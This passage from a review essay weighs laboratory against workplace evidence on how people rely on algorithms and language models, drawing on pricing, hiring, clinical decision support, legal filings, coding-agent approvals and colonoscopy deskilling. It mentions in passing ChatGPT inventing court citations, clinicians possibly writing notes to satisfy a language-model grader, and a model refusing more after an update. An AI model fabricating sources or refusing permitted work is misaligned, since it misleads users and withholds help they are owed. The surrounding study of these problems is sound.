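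Managers and staff may also resist algorithms because they don't want to lose control over decisions. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment at a drinks vending-machine business, where workers were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which products to stock. They became more willing when the algorithm took their forecasts into account. This matches the laboratory finding that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can modify its output.

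It can be hard to tell whether managers resist an algorithm because they want control or because they have information it lacks. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* describes managers who bypassed a staffing system. One of them asked whether it took account of which workers were tall and strong enough for a particular task. Amazon disputes the story's premise and says it is testing the tools at a small number of sites to give managers better information.

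### The acceptances that nobody examines

These findings don't establish that underreliance is the main problem in business, because company records, like hospital logs, don't separate unthinking acceptance from considered agreement. For example, at least half of Zara's recommendations were to leave a price unchanged, so a manager who never looked at those products would appear to have followed the advice.

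The problem is larger at Zalando, where managers' prices made up only about 7% of daily price observations. The average product category contains about 39,000 products, so nobody can have examined them all. The other 93% must include some prices that a manager would have been right to change. An experiment that blocks overrides measures the harm from unwise interventions, but it can't detect changes that managers should have made and didn't.

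Hiring records have a similar gap. Recruiters who made few exceptions to the test's ratings got better results on average, so their colleagues would probably have done better by accepting more of the ratings. But a recruiter who followed the colour ratings without reading any applications would also look good by this measure. If that recruiter turned away an applicant rated red who would have stayed for years, the firm would never find out.

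The results above support the laboratory finding that people reject too much good advice, at least in hiring and inspections and for some products. They can't be compared with the laboratory finding that people follow wrong advice, because none of them measures how often people accepted recommendations known to be wrong.

Retailers are well placed to measure that rate, since later sales often show which forecasts were badly off. Researchers could take the bad forecasts that merchants left unchanged and ask whether the merchants would have done better alone. Some merchants would need to make their own forecasts before seeing the algorithm's, as the restaurant inspectors made their own rankings. Researchers should also leave out absurd errors that almost any manager would catch, such as the $23 million textbook that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention.

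## Do people check language models at work as they do in experiments?

A stocking program gives a merchant one number to question, whereas a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces text, code or reasoning that may be right in most places and wrong in one. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found that a model suggested nearly four changes per patient to health workers' plans. A health worker could accept one change, reject another and adapt the rest, so a single override rate would describe the response poorly.

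Errors can also be harder to see in text than in a score. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 pieces of advice that a model gave in Kenyan clinics. In one, the model misread "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", which most clinicians would catch at once. But the model also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which sounds sensible unless the reader remembers that Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level. The second most common fault in the harmful advice, after unsuitable medicines, was leaving out an important possible diagnosis, which a clinician can notice only by thinking of the diagnosis without help.

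People also often choose when to consult a language model. The Kenyan clinicians had to press a button to get its advice, and *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes four kinds of request they could choose from. They used the model in 47% of 78,366 consultations. If they asked mainly when they were unsure, their records would make them look more dependent on the model than they were. An experiment that supplies advice on every case doesn't let people choose when to ask.

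### Two kinds of trial

Some trials test the effect of giving doctors access to a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians who could use a language model on written cases with physicians who had conventional resources. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another trial of access, with 60 licensed physicians who had been trained in AI.

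Other trials deliberately put errors in the model's recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares doctors who receive erroneous recommendations with doctors who receive error-free ones, and lets both groups ignore the model. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, identifies the model as ChatGPT-4o.

The two designs can give results that seem to conflict, as the radiology experiments did. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly alone, 85% with sound advice and 50% with wrong advice. A planted-error trial would find a gap of 35 percentage points between sound and wrong advice. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, an access trial would find that doctors with the model are right in

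(0.9 × 85%) + (0.1 × 50%) = 81.5% of cases

which is 11.5 points better than working alone. In this example, the model would have to be wrong in more than 43% of cases before the doctors did better without it. A planted-error trial therefore can't tell a hospital whether to adopt a model unless the hospital also knows how often the model errs on its own patients.

### Following good and bad advice alike

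The experiment by Abaluck and colleagues is closer to ordinary care because it used real patients. In two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. For each patient, they wrote a plan, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later assessed both versions of the plan. For ethical reasons, neither version affected the patient's care.

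Health workers followed 34% of the suggested changes. The researchers sorted the suggestions by whether they would bring the plan closer to the physician's or move it further away, which gives these rates:

| Type of suggestion | Followed when it moved the plan closer | Followed when it moved the plan away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
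| All, including history and examination | 37% | 34% |

Overall, the health workers followed helpful and unhelpful suggestions at almost the same rate, even though the researchers had trained them to treat the feedback as potentially flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with. They were better at telling the two apart for prescriptions and advice than for tests, where they barely distinguished them.

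These rates are approximate. Another language model, GPT-5, did the sorting, and the physician's plan stood in for the right answer. The health workers also knew that nothing would happen to the patient if they were wrong, which may have made them less careful. But the physicians' own assessments point the same way. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that by only about one point, which could be chance. The health workers noticed little of this. They reported that the model helped them give better care in 95% of encounters, and that it had made an error in 0.5%. (They had to fill in an explanation whenever they reported an error, which may have discouraged them.)

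The same experiment shows a problem with judging reliance from written records. Academic physicians who had never met the patients reviewed the plans for 59 of them and found errors in the revised plans 15.8 percentage points less often than in the originals. The physicians in the clinic found a difference of only 3.6 points for the same patients, which again could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the clinic's physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up more aggressive treatment. Either way, a reviewer who only reads the notes may think a clinician should have followed the model when a physician who saw the patient would disagree.

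### Traffic lights in Nairobi

The best field evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda replaced the button with a system that runs by itself. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, a language model reviews it and returns a colour:

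- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, and a bell appears that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious safety concern. A window opens, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the plan as it is.

If the clinician changes the plan, the model reviews it again. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one section still had a red rating at the end. Early in 2025, Penda gave the system to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The model also reviewed the other half's records without showing those clinicians anything, so Penda knew which warnings they would have seen.

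| | With warnings, at the start | With warnings, at the end | Warnings hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with a red rating on first review | 45% | 35% | 45–50% |
| Visits left in red | 35–40% | 20% | About 40% |

At first, clinicians who saw the warnings left about as many visits in red as those who didn't. Some of them had little chance to use the model, so this doesn't show that they distrusted it. The system was slow, red warnings did not appear reliably, and some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine.

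Penda fixed the delays and then began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues explained the system and coached others, and managers showed each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'. The overall rate fell to 20%, partly because clinicians learned to avoid the problems that triggered warnings. If nearly all the visits that ended in red also began in red, clinicians were still leaving more than half of the visits that began in red unresolved (20 of every 35).

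Resolving more warnings seems to have improved care. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the system. During active deployment, clinicians with the warnings made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without them. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was clearly different from zero. This change depended on coaching and technical repairs, so a laboratory study of the same software could hardly have predicted it.

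Ranking clinicians on red warnings also gives them a reason to clear the warning, perhaps by adding a phrase to the notes, whether or not they agree with it. The reduction in treatment errors was larger, between 19% and 22%, when language models rather than physicians graded the visits. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that score well with a language model. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

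The colours were an imperfect guide to treatment errors. Physicians found such errors in 68% of the visits whose treatment section ended red and 34% of those that ended green. In nearly a third of the red visits, then, the clinician may have been right to leave the warning unresolved. Clinicians who stopped checking when they saw a green tick would miss the errors in the green visits, but the study doesn't test whether any did. Researchers could test this with Penda's hidden reviews, by taking visits that the model first rated green early in the rollout and comparing clinicians who saw the tick with those who didn't. More errors among those who saw it would suggest omission errors.

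### What clinicians did with 1,000 red warnings

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed this with a randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). This time nobody added incentives to use the system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the model's favour, but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included 1, which means no effect.

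An expert panel also examined 1,000 red warnings. It considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The panel then judged whether each clinician's response was justified:

| Clinician's response to the warning | Number | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
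| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

By the panel's standard, underreliance was far more common than overreliance. In 701 cases, clinicians wrongly followed none or only part of the advice, or followed the wrong part. They wrongly followed all of it in only 15. They still engaged with the warnings, rejecting 23% outright, compared with around 80% for conventional drug-interaction alerts.

The panel may have been too harsh, though, because it worked from records. In Nigeria, reviewers who worked from records were much more favourable to the model's advice than physicians who had met the patient. In some of the 487 cases where clinicians only partly followed a warning, they may have known something they did not write down. The trial also provides little evidence on what clinicians do when the model is wrong, because the sample included so few bad warnings.

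In Agweyu and colleagues' earlier review of the button version, reviewers judged 115 of the 1,469 pieces of advice potentially harmful. Clinicians appeared to have adopted 67 of these (58%) at least in part, 25 fully and 42 partly, and did not act on the other 48. That rate is close to the nearly two-thirds of false alerts that Lyell's medical students followed. Follow-up found no patient who came to harm as a result.

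The resemblance is probably misleading. The model led clinicians to change something in only 38% of all 1,469 encounters, and it's unlikely that they were much readier to act on harmful advice than on advice in general. More likely, in some of the 67 cases the clinician had already made the harmful choice, such as an unnecessary antibiotic, and the model's advice agreed with it. The note would then match the harmful advice even though the model hadn't changed the decision. So 58% is better read as an upper limit on how often harmful advice misled these clinicians.

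Overreliance on a language model therefore occurs in ordinary care, but these studies can't establish whether it is weaker or stronger than in experiments, because none of them measured the same people's checking in both settings. Penda could do so by giving its clinicians written cases, some with deliberately false red warnings, and testing whether the clinicians who accept the most false warnings in the written cases also accept the most harmful advice with patients.

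### Court decisions that don't exist

Lawyers provide the best-known examples of people accepting a language model's output without checking it. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and courts in several countries have since dealt with similar filings. A lawyer can usually check whether a decision exists by looking it up in a legal database, so these cases are good evidence that professionals sometimes skip even an easy check in serious work that an opponent and a judge will read.

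Like aviation accident reports, court cases over made-up citations don't show how often people fail to check. Lawyers seldom say when they have used a language model to prepare a filing, and one who looks up a citation, finds nothing and deletes it leaves no public record. If the number of known cases doubles in a year, lawyers may have become more careless, more of them may be using language models, or judges may have started looking harder.

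Such a count also includes only one kind of error, the easiest to prove. If a model cites a real decision but misstates what the court held, a lawyer who checks only that the case exists will miss the mistake, and other readers may miss it too.

### Programmers who stop approving each step

Some language models now carry out work as well as giving advice. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, is a coding agent that can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions.

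This looks like growing complacency, or like the radiologists who rejected fewer of an embolism detector's findings over the years. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

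That may be true, but interruptions would probably rise even if oversight got worse. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. Suppose an agent attempts 10 harmful actions. One user decides on each action by hand, refuses eight of the harmful ones and never interrupts. Another approves everything automatically, notices four of the harmful actions and interrupts each time. The second user interrupts more but stops half as many harmful actions. If people were clicking "approve" without reading, though, switching to automatic approval wouldn't weaken oversight.

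The reasons users interrupt the agent don't settle how closely they check its work. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others the user had enough help to go on alone or wanted to do the next step personally. The comparison between new and experienced users also has a weakness. Those who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

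Approvals and interruptions also don't measure what programmers do afterwards, such as testing the finished code or asking a colleague to review it. A programmer who approves everything and then reads every changed line may be overseeing the agent well. To find out whether fewer approvals mean less oversight, researchers would need to compare how many of the agent's mistakes remain in the code people end up using, with and without automatic approval.

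Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People should correct an agent less when it needs less correcting, so intervening less isn't by itself a sign of overreliance.

### When a better model changes the reason to check

Improvement affects both how often a model is wrong and whether looking for its errors is worth the effort. Checking pays if

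error rate × chance that a check finds the error × cost of an uncaught error > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes three minutes and finds half of all errors, and an uncaught error costs an hour to put right later. Checking is worthwhile only if the model is wrong more than 3 / (0.5 × 60) = 10% of the time. A sensible user would then treat two versions of a model very differently:

| | Older model | Newer model |
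|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Worth checking? | Yes | No |
| Wrong answers accepted per 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 50% | 100% |

In an experiment with the older model, people would accept half of its wrong answers. When an employer later introduces the newer model, staff would accept all of its wrong answers, but only a fifth as many errors would get through because it makes a tenth as many. Relying on the experiment would therefore lead someone to underestimate how readily staff accept an error and greatly overestimate how many errors they let through.

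If an uncaught error wastes 30 hours instead of one, checking is worthwhile unless the model is wrong less than about 0.3% of the time, so users should keep checking the newer model. But a clinician or lawyer may be less willing to spend the three minutes when much of the harm from a mistake would fall on a patient or client. The errors that remain in a better model may also be harder to find, which would make each check less useful.

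All this assumes that users know how often the model is wrong. But they have to learn this from experience, which an update can suddenly make outdated. People may then keep checking answers that no longer need checking, or trust the model on a task where the new version is worse.

Updates also cause trouble for researchers. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run, or were running, studies of how language models affect people's performance. One described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone in a trial gets the update at the same time, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but the result describes a system that changed during the trial rather than a single model. Another expert said that the same participants would perform differently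 six months later because people would be more used to language models. Repeating a study on the latest model is also harder than rerunning an automated test, because researchers have to recruit new people.

Some of the experts proposed that AI companies keep fixed versions of their models available for research. This would prevent a model from changing during a study, but the results would still become outdated. Penda chose GPT-4o for its warnings partly because it answered quickly, and more capable models had appeared before Korom and colleagues published their results. The randomized trial used the version of GPT-4o released in May 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark" for that reason. A clinic that installed the same warning system with a newer model would have to measure again how often the warnings are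 wrong and how often its staff notice.

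## Which features of real settings explain the gaps?

Laboratory and field results do not differ in a consistent direction. Doctors reject far more drug alerts at work than students do in experiments, while radiologists in one hospital system came to accept more of an embolism detector's findings over time. Greater care at work can't explain both results. A useful explanation needs a particular feature of the job, a prediction of whether that feature leads people to accept more or less of the aid's advice, and a study that varied it.

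Part of the gap comes from how often the aid is right. When a condition is rare, most alerts are false, so a careful user rejects most of them. Part comes from facts that only the user has, such as a merchant's knowledge of which cars will soon need a new part. The gap also depends on who uses the aid and for which cases. In PRAIM, for example, radiologists chose which scans to read with AI. Other features of a job could change people's behaviour even if the aid, the cases and the user's knowledge stayed the same.

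### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in laboratory search tasks that let them look at each image for as long as they want. This seems to be mainly because people who expect to find nothing demand stronger evidence before reporting a target and stop looking sooner. Their false alarms therefore tend to fall as their misses rise.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms with invented names into the routine screening work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Half showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that the share of cancers in the radiologists' work rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours,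 knowing it was a study.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work but only 12% of the same cancers in the test session. They raised fewer false alarms in routine work (20% compared with 27%), though that difference could be due to chance. All six radiologists in the test session found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.

The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues explain that this was hard to avoid, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with 1% cancers would need thousands of normal mammograms. They argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the gap, because radiologists should try harder for patients they believe are real. But a session set aside for reading 100 mammograms may also involve fewer interruptions than a normal day, and the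 study can't separate the effect of interruptions from the effect of cancer being rare.

The false alarms give a rough check on whether the radiologists only became more reluctant to recall women in routine work. In the standard model of detection, a radiologist recalls a woman when suspicion passes some threshold, and cancer raises suspicion by a fixed amount on average. If a higher threshold alone had raised the share of missed cancers from 12% to 30%, false alarms should have fallen from 27% to about 10%. They fell only to 20%. So the radiologists may also have been somewhat worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue in routine work, which the rarity of cancer alone would not predict. But with 50 healthy cases, the gap between 10% and 20% is only five women.

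The prediction for decision aids is that people will make more omission errors and fewer commission errors at work than in a test set full of cancers. A reader study in which half the women have cancer may therefore underestimate how often radiologists miss unflagged cancers in practice. That doesn't mean the study underestimates overreliance, because radiologists would also miss more of those cancers without an aid. The mammograms in the Evans study carried marks from older detection software in both settings, so the comparison doesn't measure the marks' effect.

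An aid can also make targets rarer among the cases it doesn't flag. Suppose 0.3% of women have cancer, and an aid flags 90% of those with cancer and 10% of those without. About one in 38 flagged mammograms then shows cancer, compared with one in 3,000 unflagged ones. A radiologist might search the unflagged ones less thoroughly because they almost never show cancer, even without particularly trusting the software. The evidence on rare targets makes this plausible, but Evans and colleagues didn't measure it.

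### Being in an experiment

Experiments should understate overreliance if being watched makes people more careful, and overstate it if people relax because no patient can come to harm.

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "Laboratory" Effect*, compared the same radiologists in the clinic and in the laboratory. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. The researchers had added cases of interest to both sets. On average, the radiologists were significantly better at deciding whether to recall a woman in the clinic than in the laboratory, and they differed less from one another in the clinic.

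This seems to contradict the finding that radiologists miss more cancers in routine work. One possible reason is how researchers learn which women have cancer. A hospital often learns of a cancer because a radiologist recalled the woman, so the known cancers from a radiologist's past work will tend to include many that the same radiologist found. That would make clinical performance look better in Gur's comparison. Evans and colleagues planted cancers from cases that someone else had already screened, and deliberately included some that the original reader had missed.

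If Gur's result is right, reader studies could exaggerate both the benefits and the dangers of an aid. People who read less well in the laboratory make more errors for a good aid to correct, and may be less able to recognise a bad suggestion. Radiologists also differed more from one another in the laboratory than on the job, which could distort claims about who relies on aids most. But neither experiment compared reading with and without an aid, so they show that the setting changes how radiologists read, but not whether it makes them rely on a computer more or less.

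### Accountability

People who expect to defend their decisions might check an aid more carefully. If so, overreliance would be weaker at work than in most experiments, where participants don't have to defend their decisions.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify friends and enemies in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable. The sample was small, so the result needs to be replicated.

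Professionals may respond differently to accountability. In the simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps a researcher's instruction adds little for someone who is used to being responsible for passengers' lives. Careful pilots may also both check more and describe themselves as accountable, in which case making other pilots feel more accountable would not help.

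The effect of accountability should also depend on what people are accountable for. A doctor has a reason to check the aid's advice if she has to explain wrong diagnoses, but to accept it quickly if she has to explain long queues. At Penda Health in Nairobi, managers' rankings held clinicians accountable for meeting the language model's criteria, which is the same as being right only if the model is right. So it is too simple to predict that accountability will reduce overreliance in a workplace, where managers often measure speed or compliance because they can't measure accuracy.

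### Liability

Legal liability is a kind of accountability in which someone judges a decision after harm has happened. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the researcher Michael Bernstein describes an experiment in which members of the public acted as jurors. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that 1,334 adults took part. They read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer and decided whether the radiologist had met their duty of care. The researchers varied whether an AI had been involved and, if so, whether it had found the problem.

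According to AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page from a company that sells such software, the results were:

| What jurors learned about the AI | Radiologist liable, brain bleed | Radiologist liable, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| It flagged the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |

Radiologists who know this have a reason to act on AI flags they doubt. Bernstein told Medicine@Brown (2025) that missing something the AI found could be legally worse than missing it with no AI. Radiologists also have a reason to agree when the AI finds nothing, because that result gives them some protection, though half of the jurors still blamed the radiologist for the missed bleed. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), similarly suggests that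 experts may see agreeing with the AI as less risky than having to defend overruling it.

The pressure depends on what jurors know about the aid. When jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for missing the flagged bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. In screening, where most flags are false, a radiologist's lawyer would have good reason to tell jurors the AI's rate of false flags.

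Whether jurors blame a radiologist for an error also depends on when the radiologist reads the scan. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 mock jurors, published in *Nature Health* according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). The AI had correctly flagged a brain scan, and the radiologist had wrongly called it normal. Nearly 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with about 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. A hospital might therefore ask for an independent first reading to protect itself in court, which would change how its radiologists use the AI.

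Liability could also push people to reject an aid. Someone who cares only about blame is safer following the advice if

chance the advice is right × blame for rejecting right advice > chance it is wrong × blame for following wrong advice

Suppose an AI's flag on a brain scan is right 10% of the time, and a radiologist gets 100 units of blame for missing a bleed and one for an unnecessary second look. The expected blame is 0.1 × 100 = 10 units for rejecting the flag and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for following it, so the radiologist should follow it. Now suppose a drug warning is also right 10% of the time, but a doctor gets 20 units of blame for an injury from the interaction and 10 for withholding a drug the patient needed. The expected blame is 0.1 × 20 = 2 units for rejecting the warning and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for following it, so the doctor should override it.

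These numbers are invented, but they show how fear of lawsuits could increase compliance in radiology and reduce it in prescribing, even with equally accurate aids. In the mock-juror studies, the radiologist had always missed something, so the studies don't show how jurors would treat someone who followed a false alarm and harmed a patient. They are also vignette studies of jurors, so they can't establish that radiologists change their decisions because they fear lawsuits. The best evidence for that is the legal worry that two radiologists voiced in Kim's aneurysm experiment.

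### The cost of disagreeing

An aid can also influence people by making it more work to disagree. The simplest way is to make the aid's answer the default, so that doing nothing means accepting it. Users may also have to give a reason or get a supervisor's approval to override the aid, or the software may block the override altogether. All of these should make people follow the aid more often whether it is right or wrong, because the extra effort is the same either way.

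In the clearest test, Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues tried to stop doctors at two Philadelphia hospitals from combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that greatly increases the risk of bleeding (*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, 2011). They randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians to two groups. In one, a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered the two drugs together, which was the usual practice. In the other, the software blocked the order until the clinician phoned the pharmacy or stated that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

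The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 blocked orders, compared with 13.5% of 148 similar orders in the other group. The gap may overstate the lasting difference, since a pharmacist could easily have phoned after the 10 minutes were up. The alert also described the combination as "completely prohibited" except in urgent cases, so its wording may have contributed to the difference along with the block. Still, the effect was large, and few other findings about reliance at work come from random assignment.

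The block also delayed or prevented treatment that patients needed. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. These four were among only 52 patients whose orders set off the block. Penn Medicine reports that none of them came to harm, but the hospital's ethics board ended the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether denying the alert to the comparison group was ethical.

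These delays are the kind of commission error that researchers look for in laboratory studies, but they may not have involved automation bias. A doctor who knows that the patient needs the drug may still put off the phone call, or assume that a colleague will make it. The high override rates for ordinary drug alerts may be largely due to how easily doctors can dismiss them. An experiment in which participants accept or reject advice with one click therefore predicts little about how people use software that makes one of those choices harder.

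Strom and Schinnar also found that the block worked best in its first three months and became steadily less effective after that, although the groups still differed at the end. They did not determine whether the bleeding it prevented outweighed the harm from delayed treatment.

The effects of smaller obstacles to overriding a tool are harder to assess. Comparing Spain's police tool with Allegheny County's screening tool can't isolate the effect of a default, because the tools differ in too many other ways. Requiring a reason may add almost no effort if any reason is accepted, as with the "will monitor" that doctors often give for overriding drug alerts.

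### Months of use

People who work with an aid for months may lose some of their ability to work without it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses said they worried about this. If it happens, overreliance should grow over time, because people become less able to notice the aid's mistakes.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those done in the three months after, on days when it was switched off. Nineteen endoscopists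 took part, each of whom had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it afterwards. The fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists had become less motivated and less focused when working alone. They also point out that this decline affects how earlier trials should be interpreted. In the second period, the detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, so a trial comparing days with and without AI would show a benefit of about three points, even though both rates were below the original 28.4%.

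That figure of 25.3% can also support a different explanation, in which the patients changed and not the doctors. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by a factor of 1.21. Suppose the endoscopists were as skilled as ever, but the later patients had fewer adenomas, so that unaided detection fell to 22.4%. With AI, they should then have found adenomas in

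22.4% × 1.21 = about 27%

of patients, which is close to the 25.3% they did find. If the patients had not changed, the endoscopists would have had to lose so much skill that they did no better with AI than they had once done without it.

There is some reason to think the patients did change. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, an AI researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that this busier schedule could itself have lowered detection. Zhou adds that the researchers did not record how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so nobody can tell whether they had started to hurry.

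A few endoscopists also accounted for most of the fall. Among the five women, detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall decline. Among the 14 men, it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Unusually high rates in one period are often followed by more ordinary rates in the next, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the larger falls at the centres that started highest. The numbers of advanced adenomas and cancers found per patient did not fall.

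Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often each found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
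| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI than before. The less experienced endoscopists had been learning their job for well over a year by then, which could have hidden some loss of skill. For the experienced ones, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The AI had not helped them find more polyps, so they may never have come to depend on it.

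The two studies could both be right. The Polish endoscopists were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the endoscopists may have formed a habit of searching less rather than lost a skill. That would also fit Osmani's doubt that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Both research teams cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less over the screen when the software was on.

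Switching between rooms with and without AI did no visible harm in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at one centre by Okumura and colleagues. Half of the rooms had AI, and detection in the other half did not decline. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter by Henry and East about the same data, notes that endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in two groups of 2,356 patients. They suggest that the software may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so the patients probably differed in ways that the matching had missed. An endoscopist is indeed unlikely to overlook many growths of that size because of a few extra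 boxes on the screen.

Sánchez calls the Polish result an early signal, which seems fair. It justifies running a randomized trial but is too uncertain to support the claim that AI makes doctors worse.

Even a well-designed one-hour experiment can't show whether using an aid changes how well people work without it, because habits built up over years have little time to change. Researchers need to measure this change, which Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect, by comparing unaided work before and after weeks or months of use, and in a group that never had the aid. They would need about 800 colonoscopies in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Short experiments can detect a faster effect, such as people making less effort because they expect help, but they can't establish whether it grows, fades or carries over to days without the aid.

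### How well the explanations hold up

The table shows which way each feature should shift behaviour at work, compared with a typical experiment. "Tested" means researchers varied the feature or compared people with and without it. "Plausible" means the explanation fits the field results but lacks such a test.

| Feature of the job | Expected direction | Status | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
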